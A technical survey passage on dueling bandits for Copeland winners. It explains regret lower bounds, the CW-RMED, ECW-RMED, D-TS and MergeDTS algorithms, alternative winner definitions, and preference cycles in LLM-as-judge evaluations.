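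Komiyama and colleagues compare 27.5 with two other constants. An easier-to-compute variant of their optimal algorithm requires full evidence on every win of the arm it certifies. Here it needs evidence only on arm 1's three wins, so its constant is 3 × 16.6, or 49.7. CCB's simple constant is 2 × 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) / 0.1² = 1,600, which is 58 times the minimum of 27.5.

Much of that factor of 58 comes from looseness in CCB's bound. CCB's finer constant A₃ for this matrix is 337.5, of which 300 comes from arm 1's three pairs. That is about six times the variant's constant for the same pairs, 49.7, because CCB's analysis counts 1/Δ² = 100 duels per pair where 49.7 would suffice and assumes a regret of 1 per duel where the true regret is 1/3. Restoring the factor 4α that is missing from A₃ would widen the difference further. These figures compare the guarantee from CCB's proof with the lower bound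 for any learner, and do not measure CCB's regret on this matrix.

### What a promised Condorcet winner is worth

The same four arms appear in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015), where a different lower bound on regret applies. The paper considers learners that have to succeed only on matrices with a Condorcet winner. Such a learner can eliminate an arm by showing that it loses to any one other arm, using whichever opponent adds the least regret. Once every arm but one has been shown to lose, the remaining arm must be the winner.

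If the learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists, comparing the three cycle pairs in the four-arm matrix is enough to rule out arms 2, 3 and 4, because each loses one of those comparisons. The lower bound on Copeland regret is then 3 × 1.8 ln T = 5.4 ln T, a fifth of the bound without that knowledge.

It also means the learner can fail when a Condorcet winner isn't guaranteed to exist. If a learner has barely dueled arm 1, its data are compatible with a matrix in which arms 2 and 3 both beat arm 1. Arm 1 would then have two losses, and arms 2 and 3, with one each, would be the Copeland winners. This is why Komiyama and colleagues warned in 2016 that their optimal algorithm for Condorcet problems may not be strongly consistent for Copeland problems.

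The 2015 paper proves that, for matrices whose arms have a strict order, the lower bound on regret stays the same even if the learner can make the stronger assumption that such an order exists. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) includes a bound of this type for K ranked arms in which every pair has the same gap Δ. If each duel between two different arms adds a regret of 1, the bound is (K − 1) ln T / d(1/2 − Δ, 1/2).

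### What "asymptotic" leaves out

The lower bound describes regret on one fixed matrix as T goes to infinity. The o(ln T) term has no stated size, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of any particular length. For short runs, the leading term alone is not a valid lower bound. On the four-arm matrix, each duel adds at most 2/3 to the regret, so the regret after 100 rounds is at most 67, while 27.5 ln 100 is 127. The leading term exceeds the largest possible regret until about round 220 on this matrix, and until about round 2,800 for the five rankers.

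Garivier and colleagues studied this early period for ordinary bandits. Regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner plays all the arms about equally often because it can't yet tell them apart. After a transition, regret enters a final phase in which it grows like ln T. They warn that this final phase may often be out of reach in practice, especially with many arms. In their simulation of six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, the regret of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless T was extremely large. This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives only the leading term, because the next term is negative and of order ln ln T. At a million rounds, ln ln T is still about a fifth of ln T.

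The linear program also leaves out the regret incurred in finding its solution. The half-and-half plan for the four arms is optimal only for those particular probabilities, which the learner doesn't know at the start. The learner incurs regret while it estimates the matrix well enough to see that duels inside the cycle are worth the regret they add. Wagenmaker and Foster make this their main criticism of asymptotic theory. The constant reflects the regret of an ideal allocation of decisions, but not the data needed to find that allocation. In some problems, most of the regret comes from finding it. For reinforcement learning in an environment with a finite number of states, they report that existing algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) aims to match the constant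 for ordinary bandits with known structure while also explicitly controlling the lower-order term at finite T.

For Copeland problems, the size of this hidden term depends on the matrix, and near-ties are likely to make it large. The plan for the five rankers never compares arms 3 and 4. But a learner must estimate the gaps before it can determine that certifying arm 3 would add 35 times as much regret as certifying arm 2.

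The theorem fixes the gaps and then lets T grow, so every gap eventually becomes easy to resolve. It doesn't cover a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which requires a different kind of lower bound. For such a gap, the estimate ln T / (2Δ²) grows faster than T, so in a long enough run it exceeds the total number of duels.

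## 2016: learners that approach the minimum

The lower bound on regret corresponds to a learner that already knows the preference matrix and only has to collect evidence. A learner without that knowledge can imitate it by estimating the matrix, solving the linear program for the estimates, and dueling the pairs that the solution specifies. Komiyama and colleagues built an algorithm this way and proved that its regret matches their lower bound in the long run. In the same year, Wu and Liu published a simpler algorithm that draws random guesses at the matrix and acts on them. Its guarantee is weaker, but it often had lower regret in experiments.

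### CW-RMED

Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm is called Copeland Winners Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (CW-RMED). It keeps a list of pairs to duel, initially every pair, and repeats these steps.

1. It duels each pair that has had fewer than α√(ln t) duels, and each pair whose estimated p_ij is within β / ln ln t of 1/2. The settings α and β can be any positive numbers.
2. It works through the list, dueling each pair once. After each duel, it updates its estimates and finds the arms that would be Copeland winners if the estimates were exact.
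3. If the duels so far satisfy every condition of the linear program for one of these arms, it puts that arm's duel against itself on the next list.
4. Otherwise, it solves the linear program for each of these arms and picks the arm with the lowest regret. It puts that arm's duel against itself on the next list, along with every pair that has had fewer duels than the solution requires.

The required number of duels for each pair is proportional to ln t, so pairs fall below it again from time to time and CW-RMED returns to them. The next list can also include an arm paired with itself, according to the explanation in the paper's text, although one line of the pseudocode admits only pairs of different arms.

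Step 1 matters because the plan depends on accurate estimates. With α = 3, step 1 has given every pair about 11 duels by round one million. An estimate from 11 duels has a standard error of 0.15, while the largest gap among the five rankers is 0.039, so a plan based on such estimates is close to a guess. Pairs in the plan get more duels, so their estimates improve. Without step 1, pairs outside the plan could keep a wrong estimate forever. The number of duels step 1 adds grows as √(ln t), too slowly to affect the leading term.

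The guarantee is that expected regret is at most

(the smallest V(i₁) over all Copeland winners i₁) × ln T + o(ln T).

This is the lower bound with the sign of the last term changed, so no strongly consistent learner can have a smaller leading term.

However, the o(ln T) term can be enormous. The proof allows a pair with gap Δ to stay inside the band around 1/2 in step 1 for exp(exp(2β/Δ)) rounds. With β = 0.01, the value in the experiments, and the gap of 0.003 between arms 4 and 5, that is about 10³⁴¹ rounds. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that β is necessary only for the proof, and they got almost the same experimental results with β = 0.

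### When there is more than one best plan

The theorem assumes that a single winner has the lowest V and that each winner's linear program has a single optimal solution. The proof needs these assumptions so that small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the plan.

Taken literally, the second assumption fails on every matrix with more than one Copeland winner. Of any two winners, one loses to the other, and the conditions for certifying the loser don't involve that pair. Duels between the two add no regret, so an optimal plan can include any number of them up to the program's limit. For the five rankers, the plan that certifies arm 2 can include any number of duels between arms 2 and 3 up to that limit. The numbers of duels that do add regret in that plan are unique, so the conclusion should still hold.

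A tie between winners is more serious. Komiyama and colleagues constructed a five-arm matrix, MultiSol, in which three winners form a cycle and each beats the other two arms with probability 0.8. Certifying any one of them adds the same regret, 3.2 ln T. Tiny changes in the estimates can switch the plan from one winner to another, and a learner that keeps switching could incur the regret of certifying all three. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the simplified version of the algorithm still did well in their simulation.

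### ECW-RMED

The number of conditions in the linear program can grow exponentially with K. The learner can check them easily by sorting the evidence on the relevant pairs and adding up only the smallest values, but finding the best plan is harder. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the general ellipsoid method solves such programs in polynomial time but is very slow in practice. They ran only a simplified version, Efficient CW-RMED (ECW-RMED).

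ECW-RMED follows the same steps with simpler conditions. To certify arm i₁ as a winner, it requires

- full evidence on every pair that i₁ wins, so that i₁ can't have more than L_C losses, and
- enough evidence that every other arm has at least L_C losses.

The second requirement splits into a separate small problem for each arm, because every pair has only one loser. If i₁ beats the arm, the first requirement already proves one of its losses, which leaves m = L_C − 1 to prove. If the arm beats i₁, m = L_C. For each loss, the learner calculates the regret of collecting full evidence on it and sorts the losses from cheapest to most expensive. Komiyama and colleagues prove that an optimal solution always puts equal evidence on the h cheapest losses and none on the rest. Each of them gets a share of

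1 / (h − m + 1)

of full evidence, for some h between m and the number of available losses. The learner can try every h and keep the best.

Suppose an arm has three losses, and two are needed to rule it out as a winner. Full evidence on the three losses would add regret of 10 ln T, 20 ln T and 25 ln T respectively. Full evidence on the first two adds 30 ln T, while half of the full evidence on all three adds 27.5 ln T. Half is enough because the arm could have fewer than two losses only if it actually won at least two of the three pairs, and the evidence against any two such wins adds up to a full unit.

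The simplified conditions are at least as strong as the original ones, so ECW-RMED's constant is at least the minimum. The two constants are equal if there are at least two winners, because the optimal plan then also requires full evidence on every win of i₁, as it did for the five rankers.

With a single winner, the difference can be large. In the four-arm matrix above, the constants are 49.7 and 27.5. Komiyama and colleagues built a five-arm matrix called Gap to make the difference as clear as possible:

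| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Arm 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Arm 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Arm 4 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Arm 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Arm 1 is the only winner, with one loss. It beats arm 4 by only 0.01, so collecting full evidence on that pair takes about 5,000 ln T duels, each with a regret of 1/4. ECW-RMED requires this evidence, which gives it a regret constant of about 1,250. But arm 1 would remain a winner if only that result were reversed, because no other arm would have fewer than two losses. The optimal plan therefore skips the pair and collects full evidence on eight other pairs, all with a gap of 0.3, for a regret constant of about 11.

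### What happens to C and L_C

CCB's bound grows with the number of winners because CCB may test each of them against every other arm. ECW-RMED certifies a single winner, so its bound has no factor of C. Komiyama and colleagues show that its constant is at most

(1 / d(1/2 + Δ_min, 1/2)) × Σ (1 + L_i / (L_i − L_C + 1)),

where the sum is over every arm i except the certified winner and L_i is the number of arms that beat arm i. The 1 is for the pair of arm i and the winner. The fraction is for proving arm i's losses, with an equal share of evidence on each.

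If L_C = 1, the fraction is 1 for every arm, so the sum is 2(K − 1). For larger L_C, the fraction depends on how close arm i is to winning. When L_C = 10, an arm with 50 losses needs 1/41 of full evidence on each loss, or about 1.2 units in total, while an arm with 10 losses needs full evidence on each loss, or 10 units.

So L_C matters when many arms are nearly as good as the winners. Komiyama and colleagues take the worst case to be about half of the arms having only L_C losses, which gives the bound

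(K / d(1/2 + Δ_min, 1/2)) × ((L_C + 3)/2 + L_C²/K).

This case can't occur when L_C is small, because at most 2d + 1 arms can lose to d or fewer others. Applying that limit to the sum shows that, for L_C of at least 1, it is at most

2(K − 1) + (L_C − 1)(2L_C + 2 ln K).

With 136 arms and L_C = 10, this is about 540, compared with 984 from the paper's bound and 270 when L_C = 1. The number of losses therefore adds a term of order L_C² to the constant instead of multiplying K. That term dominates once L_C is well above √K, and it brings the constant back to order K² when L_C is a fixed fraction of K.

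This is consistent with the result of Beretta and colleagues that finding a winner takes order KL_C comparisons even without noise. With noise, a learner can collect a little evidence on each of many losses, which it can't do without noise because a single duel settles a pair. It still has to duel all those pairs at least once, but that part of the regret doesn't grow with T.

### The five rankers

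The five rankers have three winners, so ECW-RMED's constant equals the minimum. The linear program's values are 262 for arm 2, 727 for arm 1 and 9,114 for arm 3. Once its estimates are good enough, ECW-RMED certifies arm 2, and its regret grows as 262 ln T.

On the scale of Zoghi and colleagues, this constant doubles to 524, and CCB's constant of 92,600 is 177 times as large. But CCB's proof effectively uses the smaller scale, on which the ratio is about 350, as given earlier.

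The two general bounds are far too loose to predict this because they use the smallest gap in the matrix, 0.003, for every pair. They give constants of about 444,000 and 611,000, whereas ECW-RMED's actual constant does not involve the pair of arms 4 and 5. The bounds are useful for seeing how regret depends on K, C and L_C, but not for estimating regret on a particular matrix.

### Double Thompson Sampling

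Wu and Liu's algorithm, Double Thompson Sampling (D-TS), uses Thompson sampling instead of solving a linear program. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws a random value for each unknown quantity from a distribution based on the data, then acts as if those values were true. If arm i has won w duels against arm j and lost s, D-TS draws p_ij from a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and s + 1. This distribution is centered near the observed share of wins and narrows with more duels.

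Suppose arm 2 has won 33 of 60 duels against arm 4. About 22% of D-TS's draws are then below 1/2, and on those draws it acts as if arm 4 were better. If arm 2 has instead won 53% of 7,700 duels, fewer than one draw in ten million is below 1/2. D-TS therefore gives more duels to pairs that are still uncertain, without an explicit rule for exploring.

In each round, D-TS does the following.

1. It computes the same optimistic and pessimistic estimates as CCB, and keeps only the arms with the highest optimistic score.
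2. It draws a value for every pair and counts how many arms each remaining arm beats according to these values. The arm with the most wins becomes the first arm, and D-TS breaks ties at random.
3. It draws a fresh set of values for the other arms' chances against the first arm. Arms with a confirmed win over the first arm are not eligible. The second arm is the one with the highest value. The first arm is also eligible, with a value of exactly 1/2.
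4. It duels the two arms and updates the counts.

Drawing a second, independent set of values lets the first arm be compared with itself when none of the other values is above 1/2. It also makes the proof easier, because choosing the second arm for a fixed first arm is like an ordinary bandit problem.

Step 1 prevents D-TS from getting stuck on an arm that wins by large margins but beats fewer arms than the Copeland winner. Wu and Liu give the example of an arm 1 that beats every other arm with probability 0.501, and an arm 2 that loses to arm 1 but always beats the rest. In the random draws, arm 1 wins only about half of its pairs, while arm 2 wins nearly all of them. Without step 1, D-TS could keep choosing arm 2 as the first arm for a very long time. With step 1, arm 2 eventually drops out because it has a confirmed loss to arm 1, while arm 1 has no confirmed losses.

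The exclusion in step 3 matters when a Copeland winner loses to a non-winner. That non-winner's value against the winner is nearly always above 1/2, so without the exclusion the two would duel forever. Wu and Liu tested a version without either elimination, and its regret did not level off on a matrix of this kind. The same version worked well on the five rankers, where each winner loses only to another winner.

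### Why the number of winners comes back

Wu and Liu first prove a general bound of order K² log T. A first arm i and an opponent j that it beats duel about ln T / d(p_ij, 1/2) times, because after that a draw falls on the wrong side of 1/2 with probability about 1/T. If i loses to j, they duel up to 4α ln T / Δ_ij² times, since the confidence interval has to rule j out. With α = 0.51, this is about four times as many duels. The factor K² arises because any of the K arms may be the first arm, and each has K − 1 opponents.

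A sharper bound requires one extra condition. For each non-winner, the opponent that beats it by the (L_C + 1)-th widest margin must do so by strictly more than all the opponents after it. The leading terms are then of these orders:

- KC log T, for rounds in which the first arm is a winner,
- K(L_C + 1) log T, for non-winners against the L_C + 1 opponents that beat them by the widest margins,
- K² log log T, for non-winners against everyone else.

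The double logarithm comes from using the first bound to prove the second, a method Wu and Liu call back substitution. Suppose a non-winner is the first arm N times. In those rounds, D-TS faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the best choices are the opponents most likely to beat that arm, so it chooses any weaker opponent only about log N times. The proof of the first bound shows that N is at most of order K log T, so log N is at most about log log T + log K.

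The factor of C, which Komiyama and colleagues had removed, returns because D-TS breaks ties between winners at random. Every winner keeps being chosen as the first arm, so D-TS tests each of them against the non-winners. On the five rankers, this adds up to 727 + 262 + 9,114, or about 10,100, of which nine tenths is for arm 3. Certifying arm 2 alone would take 262. The theorem's second term adds about 4,000, giving a leading constant of about 14,000 on the smaller regret scale.

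Wu and Liu's improved version, D-TS+, changes only the way of breaking ties in step 2. For each tied arm i, it estimates the regret of comparing i with all its opponents,

Σ over j of r_ij / d(p_ij, 1/2),

using the values just drawn, and picks the arm with the lowest total. With the true probabilities of the five rankers, the totals are exactly the three values above, so D-TS+ would choose arm 2. The formula leaves out the regret of proving that non-winners lose to other arms, but on the five rankers the only such loss needed is between two winners and adds no regret.

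Wu and Liu prove only that D-TS+ satisfies the same regret bound as D-TS. They conjecture that the first term of its bound is of order K log T, without the factor of C, and leave the proof to future work. The D-TS+ rule for choosing among winners also can't help when certifying each winner incurs the same regret. Wu and Liu note that people may welcome a variety of winners in some applications, such as restaurant recommendations.

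### Tests against CCB

Komiyama and colleagues first compared constants without running any algorithm. The averages are for the same 10,000 sets of 16 rankers that gave CCB's constant of 880,000:

| | Average constant |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any strongly consistent learner (reached by CW-RMED) | 670 |
| ECW-RMED | 730 |
| CCB | 880,000 |

The simplification in ECW-RMED therefore increases regret by only about 9% on typical search data, compared with a factor of more than 100 on the Gap matrix. CCB's actual regret is much closer to that of the other learners than you would expect from its constant.

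They then simulated 100 runs of each algorithm on several matrices. Some came from the Microsoft data, with 16 or 64 rankers. Others included Gap, MultiSol and a matrix of preferences among 16 types of sushi, based on a survey of 5,000 Japanese people. In the sushi matrix, mildly fatty tuna is the Condorcet winner, although it beats fatty tuna with a probability of only 0.512. ECW-RMED had lower regret than CCB on every matrix. With 16 rankers and no Condorcet winner, its regret was less than a third of CCB's.

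For most matrices, ECW-RMED's regret in long runs grew at about the rate predicted by its constant, a closer match to theory than RUCB or CCB achieved. However, to keep the search problems manageable, Komiyama and colleagues excluded sets with gaps below 0.005 for 16 rankers and below 0.0005 for 64, so the tests with 16 rankers don't show what happens with the closest pairs.

RMED1, their 2015 algorithm for problems with a Condorcet winner, did best when the search rankers had one. Both RMED1 and RUCB had high regret on the matrices without a Condorcet winner. This fits the warning that an optimal Condorcet learner can fail on cycles.

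### Tests of D-TS and D-TS+

Wu and Liu compared their algorithms with ECW-RMED, CCB, SCB and several others. They shuffled the arms in each run, and used 500 runs for problems with fewer than 10 arms and 100 runs for those with 16 or 32. The table compares D-TS+ with ECW-RMED on problems without a Condorcet winner.

| Problem | Arms | Winners | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rankers | 5 | 3 | D-TS+ |
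| Gap | 5 | 1 | D-TS+ |
| Three groups of arms with cycles | 9 | 3 | ECW-RMED |
| Microsoft rankers | 16 | 3 | D-TS+ up to about 5 million rounds |
| Microsoft rankers | 32 | 2 | D-TS+, by a wider margin |

On the five rankers, D-TS had higher regret than ECW-RMED because it kept exploring all three winners. D-TS+, the algorithm with less than a tenth of CCB's regret, had lower regret than both. Better tie-breaking can't help on the nine-arm problem, because its three winners are equivalent by symmetry.

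An algorithm that is optimal in the long run can still do worse than others over millions of rounds. ECW-RMED calculates how many duels it needs from its current estimates, so it may spend a long time collecting evidence about a poor arm that looked like a winner through early luck. With Thompson sampling, every arm always has some chance of winning the random draws, so a good arm with a bad start is tried again sooner. D-TS and D-TS+ also beat RMED1 and ECW-RMED on the five rankers that do have a Condorcet winner.

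ECW-RMED's regret also varied more between runs than that of D-TS+. On the five rankers after a million rounds, its standard deviation was almost 200% of its mean, so a few runs must have had very high regret. The standard deviation for D-TS+ was 13% of ECW-RMED's mean regret. Wu and Liu attribute the difference to pairs with probabilities close to 1/2. Step 1 of ECW-RMED may contribute, because at a million rounds and β = 0.01 its band around 1/2 has a half-width of 0.0038. A run that has dueled arms 4 and 5 many thousands of times will have an estimated gap close to the true 0.003, which is inside the band, and will then keep dueling them. The half-width stays above 0.003 until about round 1.5 × 10¹². Most runs avoid this problem because an estimate from a dozen duels usually falls well outside the band.

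On the Gap matrix, ECW-RMED's regret depended on how the arms were numbered. With the arms in their original order, it was lower than its leading constant predicts, but it rose to the predicted level when Wu and Liu shuffled them. Komiyama and colleagues had reported similarly good results for the original order, so their experiment on this matrix probably overstates the algorithm's performance.

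Wu and Liu also tested delayed feedback, since a search engine may process clicks in batches. They delivered results only every d rounds. ECW-RMED's regret increased much faster with d than that of the two sampling algorithms. Even on the nine-arm problem, where it otherwise did best, it fell behind once d exceeded about 300 in runs of a million rounds.

Wu and Liu also tested D-TS on the 500-arm matrix that Zoghi and colleagues had built for SCB, with only ten runs because of the computing time. D-TS had much lower regret than SCB, even though its regret bound includes terms of order K² and K³ and SCB's doesn't. The D-TS bound is probably loose, as Wu and Liu themselves think. They note that the elimination in step 1, which much of the proof relies on, rarely happens in practice.

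The main practical problem with D-TS at this scale is computing time, since it draws a value for every pair in every round. According to *MergeDTS*, a D-TS run of 100 million rounds took 5.2 days for 136 rankers and would take about 100 days for 700. The MergeDTS algorithm took about two hours for 136 rankers and under three hours for 700.

### MergeDTS on cycles

MergeDTS is fast because it divides the arms into small batches, compares arms only within a batch, and permanently removes any arm with a confirmed loss to another arm in its batch. It merges the batches as they shrink. This is safe when there is a Condorcet winner, even if the other arms form cycles, because the winner cannot be removed as long as the confidence intervals are correct.

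The researchers tested this on a matrix with a Condorcet winner that beats each of 19 other arms with probability 0.51. The 19 arms sit in a circle, and each one always beats the arms on one side and always loses to those on the other. MergeDTS had about a tenth of the regret of Self-Sparring, which ranks arms by their average chance of winning a duel. RMED1 did better than MergeDTS because it can rule out an arm that always loses to another weak arm. In a run of 10 million rounds, this takes about 23 duels, while showing that the arm loses to the winner takes about 80,000. When the researchers lowered the win probabilities within the circle to 0.51 and raised the winner's to 0.6, RMED1 could no longer rule out arms so quickly this way, and MergeDTS did better.

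They also ran MergeDTS without a Condorcet winner, on Wu and Liu's set of 32 rankers with two Copeland winners. One winner loses only to the other, which loses only to a non-winner. Over 100 runs of 10 million rounds each, MergeDTS had the lowest average regret of the algorithms tested, including D-TS, which has a regret guarantee for this problem.

MergeDTS removed one of the two winners in 99 of the runs and both in the remaining run. Call the winners A and B, where A beats B, and let X be the non-winner that beats A. Under the removal rule, A can remove B and X can then remove A, which leaves no winner. Usually other arms remove X first, since it loses to several of them.

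A run that loses both winners cannot recover. It settles on an arm that beats at most 29 others and adds at least 1/31 to the regret in every later round. The regret of D-TS grows only logarithmically, so if MergeDTS keeps failing in about 1% of runs, its average regret will eventually exceed that of D-TS. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 5%. The researchers tuned the settings on a problem with a Condorcet winner, and they expect more failures when there are more Copeland winners or when each winner loses to several arms.

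## 2015 to 2026: is the Copeland winner the right target?

The algorithms and bounds so far are all for finding the Copeland winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) argued that another target is better, because copying an arm can change which arms are Copeland winners, and a Copeland winner can lose to an arm that isn't one. The paper appeared in the same year as CCB, and Masrour Zoghi co-wrote both.

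### Copies of an arm

Take K + 3 arms, of which a₁, a₂ and a₃ each beat all K others. Among themselves, a₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₃ and a₃ beats a₁. All three have K + 1 wins, so all three are Copeland winners. Now add a₀, an exact copy of a₁. It ties with a₁ and has the same results against everyone else. Since there are now ties, one can count the score in several ways, and Dudík and colleagues tried three:

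| Arm | Wins | Wins and ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ and a₁ | K + 1 | K + 3 | K |
| a₂ | K + 1 | K + 2 | K − 1 |
| a₃ | K + 2 | K + 3 | K + 1 |

The middle column includes each arm's tie with itself. Arm a₃ gains because it beats the same rival twice, and a₂ suffers because it loses to the same rival twice. Under all three counts a₂ stops being a winner, although the learner has no new option.

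The same thing happens to the five rankers. If an exact copy of arm 1 is added, arm 2 has four wins and is the only Copeland winner. If the copy is very slightly worse than arm 1, arms 1 and 2 have four wins each and are both Copeland winners. Arm 3 is no longer a winner in either case.

This worried Dudík and colleagues because their learner chooses among policies, which are rules for picking an action in each situation, such as a user's query. A large set of policies may contain many that act identically, whereas an engineer testing five search rankers can leave out any duplicates.

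### A winner that loses

Their other objection comes with a five-arm example, converted here to probabilities:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| Arm 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Arm 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Arm 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Arm 5 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

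Arm 4 beats three arms and is the only Copeland winner, but it loses to arm 1 in three duels out of four. The same objection applies to any rule that picks a single arm when there is no Condorcet winner, because every arm then loses to some other arm.

Dudík and colleagues therefore let the learner randomize. Their target, the von Neumann winner, is a lottery that plays arm i with probability w_i, chosen so that

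Σ over i of w_i p_ij ≥ 1/2 for every arm j.

No arm beats the lottery on average, and such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each choose an arm and the arms duel for a point, both players face the same rules, so neither can have an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a lottery that wins at least half the time against any arm. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always plays it.

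In the example, the von Neumann winner plays arms 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each. It breaks even against those three, wins 51.7% of duels against arm 4 and wins 50.8% against arm 5. For the five rankers, it plays arms 1 and 2 about 35% of the time each and arm 3 about 30%. Adding copies of an arm does no harm, because the copies split the original arm's probability.

Arm 4 beats arms 2 and 3, so two times out of three the lottery plays an arm that loses to arm 4. The lottery beats arm 4 on average only because arm 1 beats arm 4 by a wide margin. That may be acceptable for a search engine that can show different rankers to different users, but a company that has to choose one ranker can't use a lottery.

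### Other definitions of the best arm

The Borda winner is the arm most likely to beat a random opponent. The random-walk winner is the arm where a random walk spends the most time, if the walk moves from the current arm to each arm with probability proportional to that arm's chance of beating the current one. Both rules pick arm 4 in the example above and arm 2 among the five rankers.

Neither rule always picks the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, while B beats C with probability 0.99. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average chance of winning is 0.51 and B's is 0.74. Both rules choose B.

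Voting theory also offers sets of winners that, like the Copeland rule, use only who beats whom. One is the top cycle, the smallest group that beats everyone outside it. Two others are never larger than the top cycle:

- The uncovered set leaves out any arm i for which some other arm beats i and also everything that i beats.
- The Banks set comes from groups of arms without cycles. If no arm outside such a group beats all its members, the group's best arm belongs to the set.

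For the five rankers, all of these sets consist of arms 1, 2 and 3. In the example of Dudík and colleagues, the top cycle contains all five arms, while the uncovered set and the Banks set both consist of arms 1, 3 and 4. Arm 2 is in neither of these two sets because arm 4 beats arm 2 and both of the arms that arm 2 beats, 3 and 5. The von Neumann winner still gives arm 2 probability 1/3.

In 2016, Siddartha Ramamohan, Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal gave confidence-interval algorithms that target the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set, with regret bounds of order K² log T. Testing every pair gives regret of the same order, so targeting one of these sets instead of the Copeland winner means losing CCB's better guarantee.

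### How often the definitions agree

Zoghi and colleagues replied that the Copeland winner is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner because it is a single arm, always exists, and is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They saw good reason to require the last property, which the Borda and random-walk winners lack.

They also measured how often the definitions overlap, using matrices sampled from the 136 Microsoft rankers. Two definitions overlap if they share at least one winning arm. For the von Neumann winner, every arm with positive probability counts as a winning arm.

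| Definitions | Matrices with an overlap |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Copeland and random walk | 56.15% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |
| von Neumann and random walk | 82.11% |
| von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Borda and random walk | 94.81% |

The 99.94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Copeland and von Neumann winners agree automatically on every matrix with a Condorcet winner, and a lottery over several arms has several chances to include a Copeland winner. Stronger evidence is that the lottery included all the Copeland winners in 94.2% of the matrices. Dudík and colleagues also found that, among more than a million sampled matrices, no lottery covered more than five arms and the vast majority covered one or three.

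On this data, an engineer who switches from the Copeland rule to a lottery usually still chooses among the same few arms, while switching to the Borda rule changes the winner about half the time. These figures, like the measured values of C and L_C, come from one dataset and one click model.

### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Developers now compare language models much as search engines compare rankers, with people or other models as judges. Whether the choice of target matters in these comparisons depends on how often the judgments form cycles.

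A single judge's preferences can be inconsistent even on one prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare three language models' answers to each instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it judged, with the highest rate when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

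Stronger judges contradict themselves less often. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and one set of GPT-4o labels had cycles in only 2% of triplets. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict made pairwise judgments more accurate but less consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on AI judges and concluded that inconsistency is common, varies by model and task, and gets worse with weaker judges. All of the judges named here are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones are probably inconsistent less often.

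*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two causes of cycles. If the answers are nearly equal, the judge may not be able to tell them apart, so its choices are partly noise. If one answer is the most rigorous, another the most vivid and a third the most detailed, the judge may favor a different quality in each comparison. More comparisons would remove a cycle caused by noise, but not one caused by the judge favoring different qualities.

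Choosing a model depends on average preferences over many prompts, where cycles are much rarer. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and found no cycle among 20 models. They found a few when they used a cheaper procedure that judged each pair once, in a random order. *Game Arena* (2026) reports the same pattern for game results, which involve no judge. Eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and deduction. The full data had no cycles, and those in smaller samples disappeared as the number of games grew.

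Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found many more cycles, but with little data behind each matrix. They divided 63 language models into groups of seven with similar ability and used ten AI judges. Each of their 3,600 matrices recorded one judge's preferences within one group over only five questions, and 1,249 (34.7%) contained a cycle. The judges had scored each answer separately, so cycles could arise only from combining preferences across questions, as in the Condorcet paradox. With so few questions and such similar models, chance probably explains many of the cycles.

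There is less evidence from human judges. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The datasets covered text, image generation, search and questions about images, and each had a Condorcet winner. In the data on questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all the other models, while three models below it formed a cycle: Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A cycle below the winner doesn't affect who wins, and RUCB would find the winner on all of these datasets.

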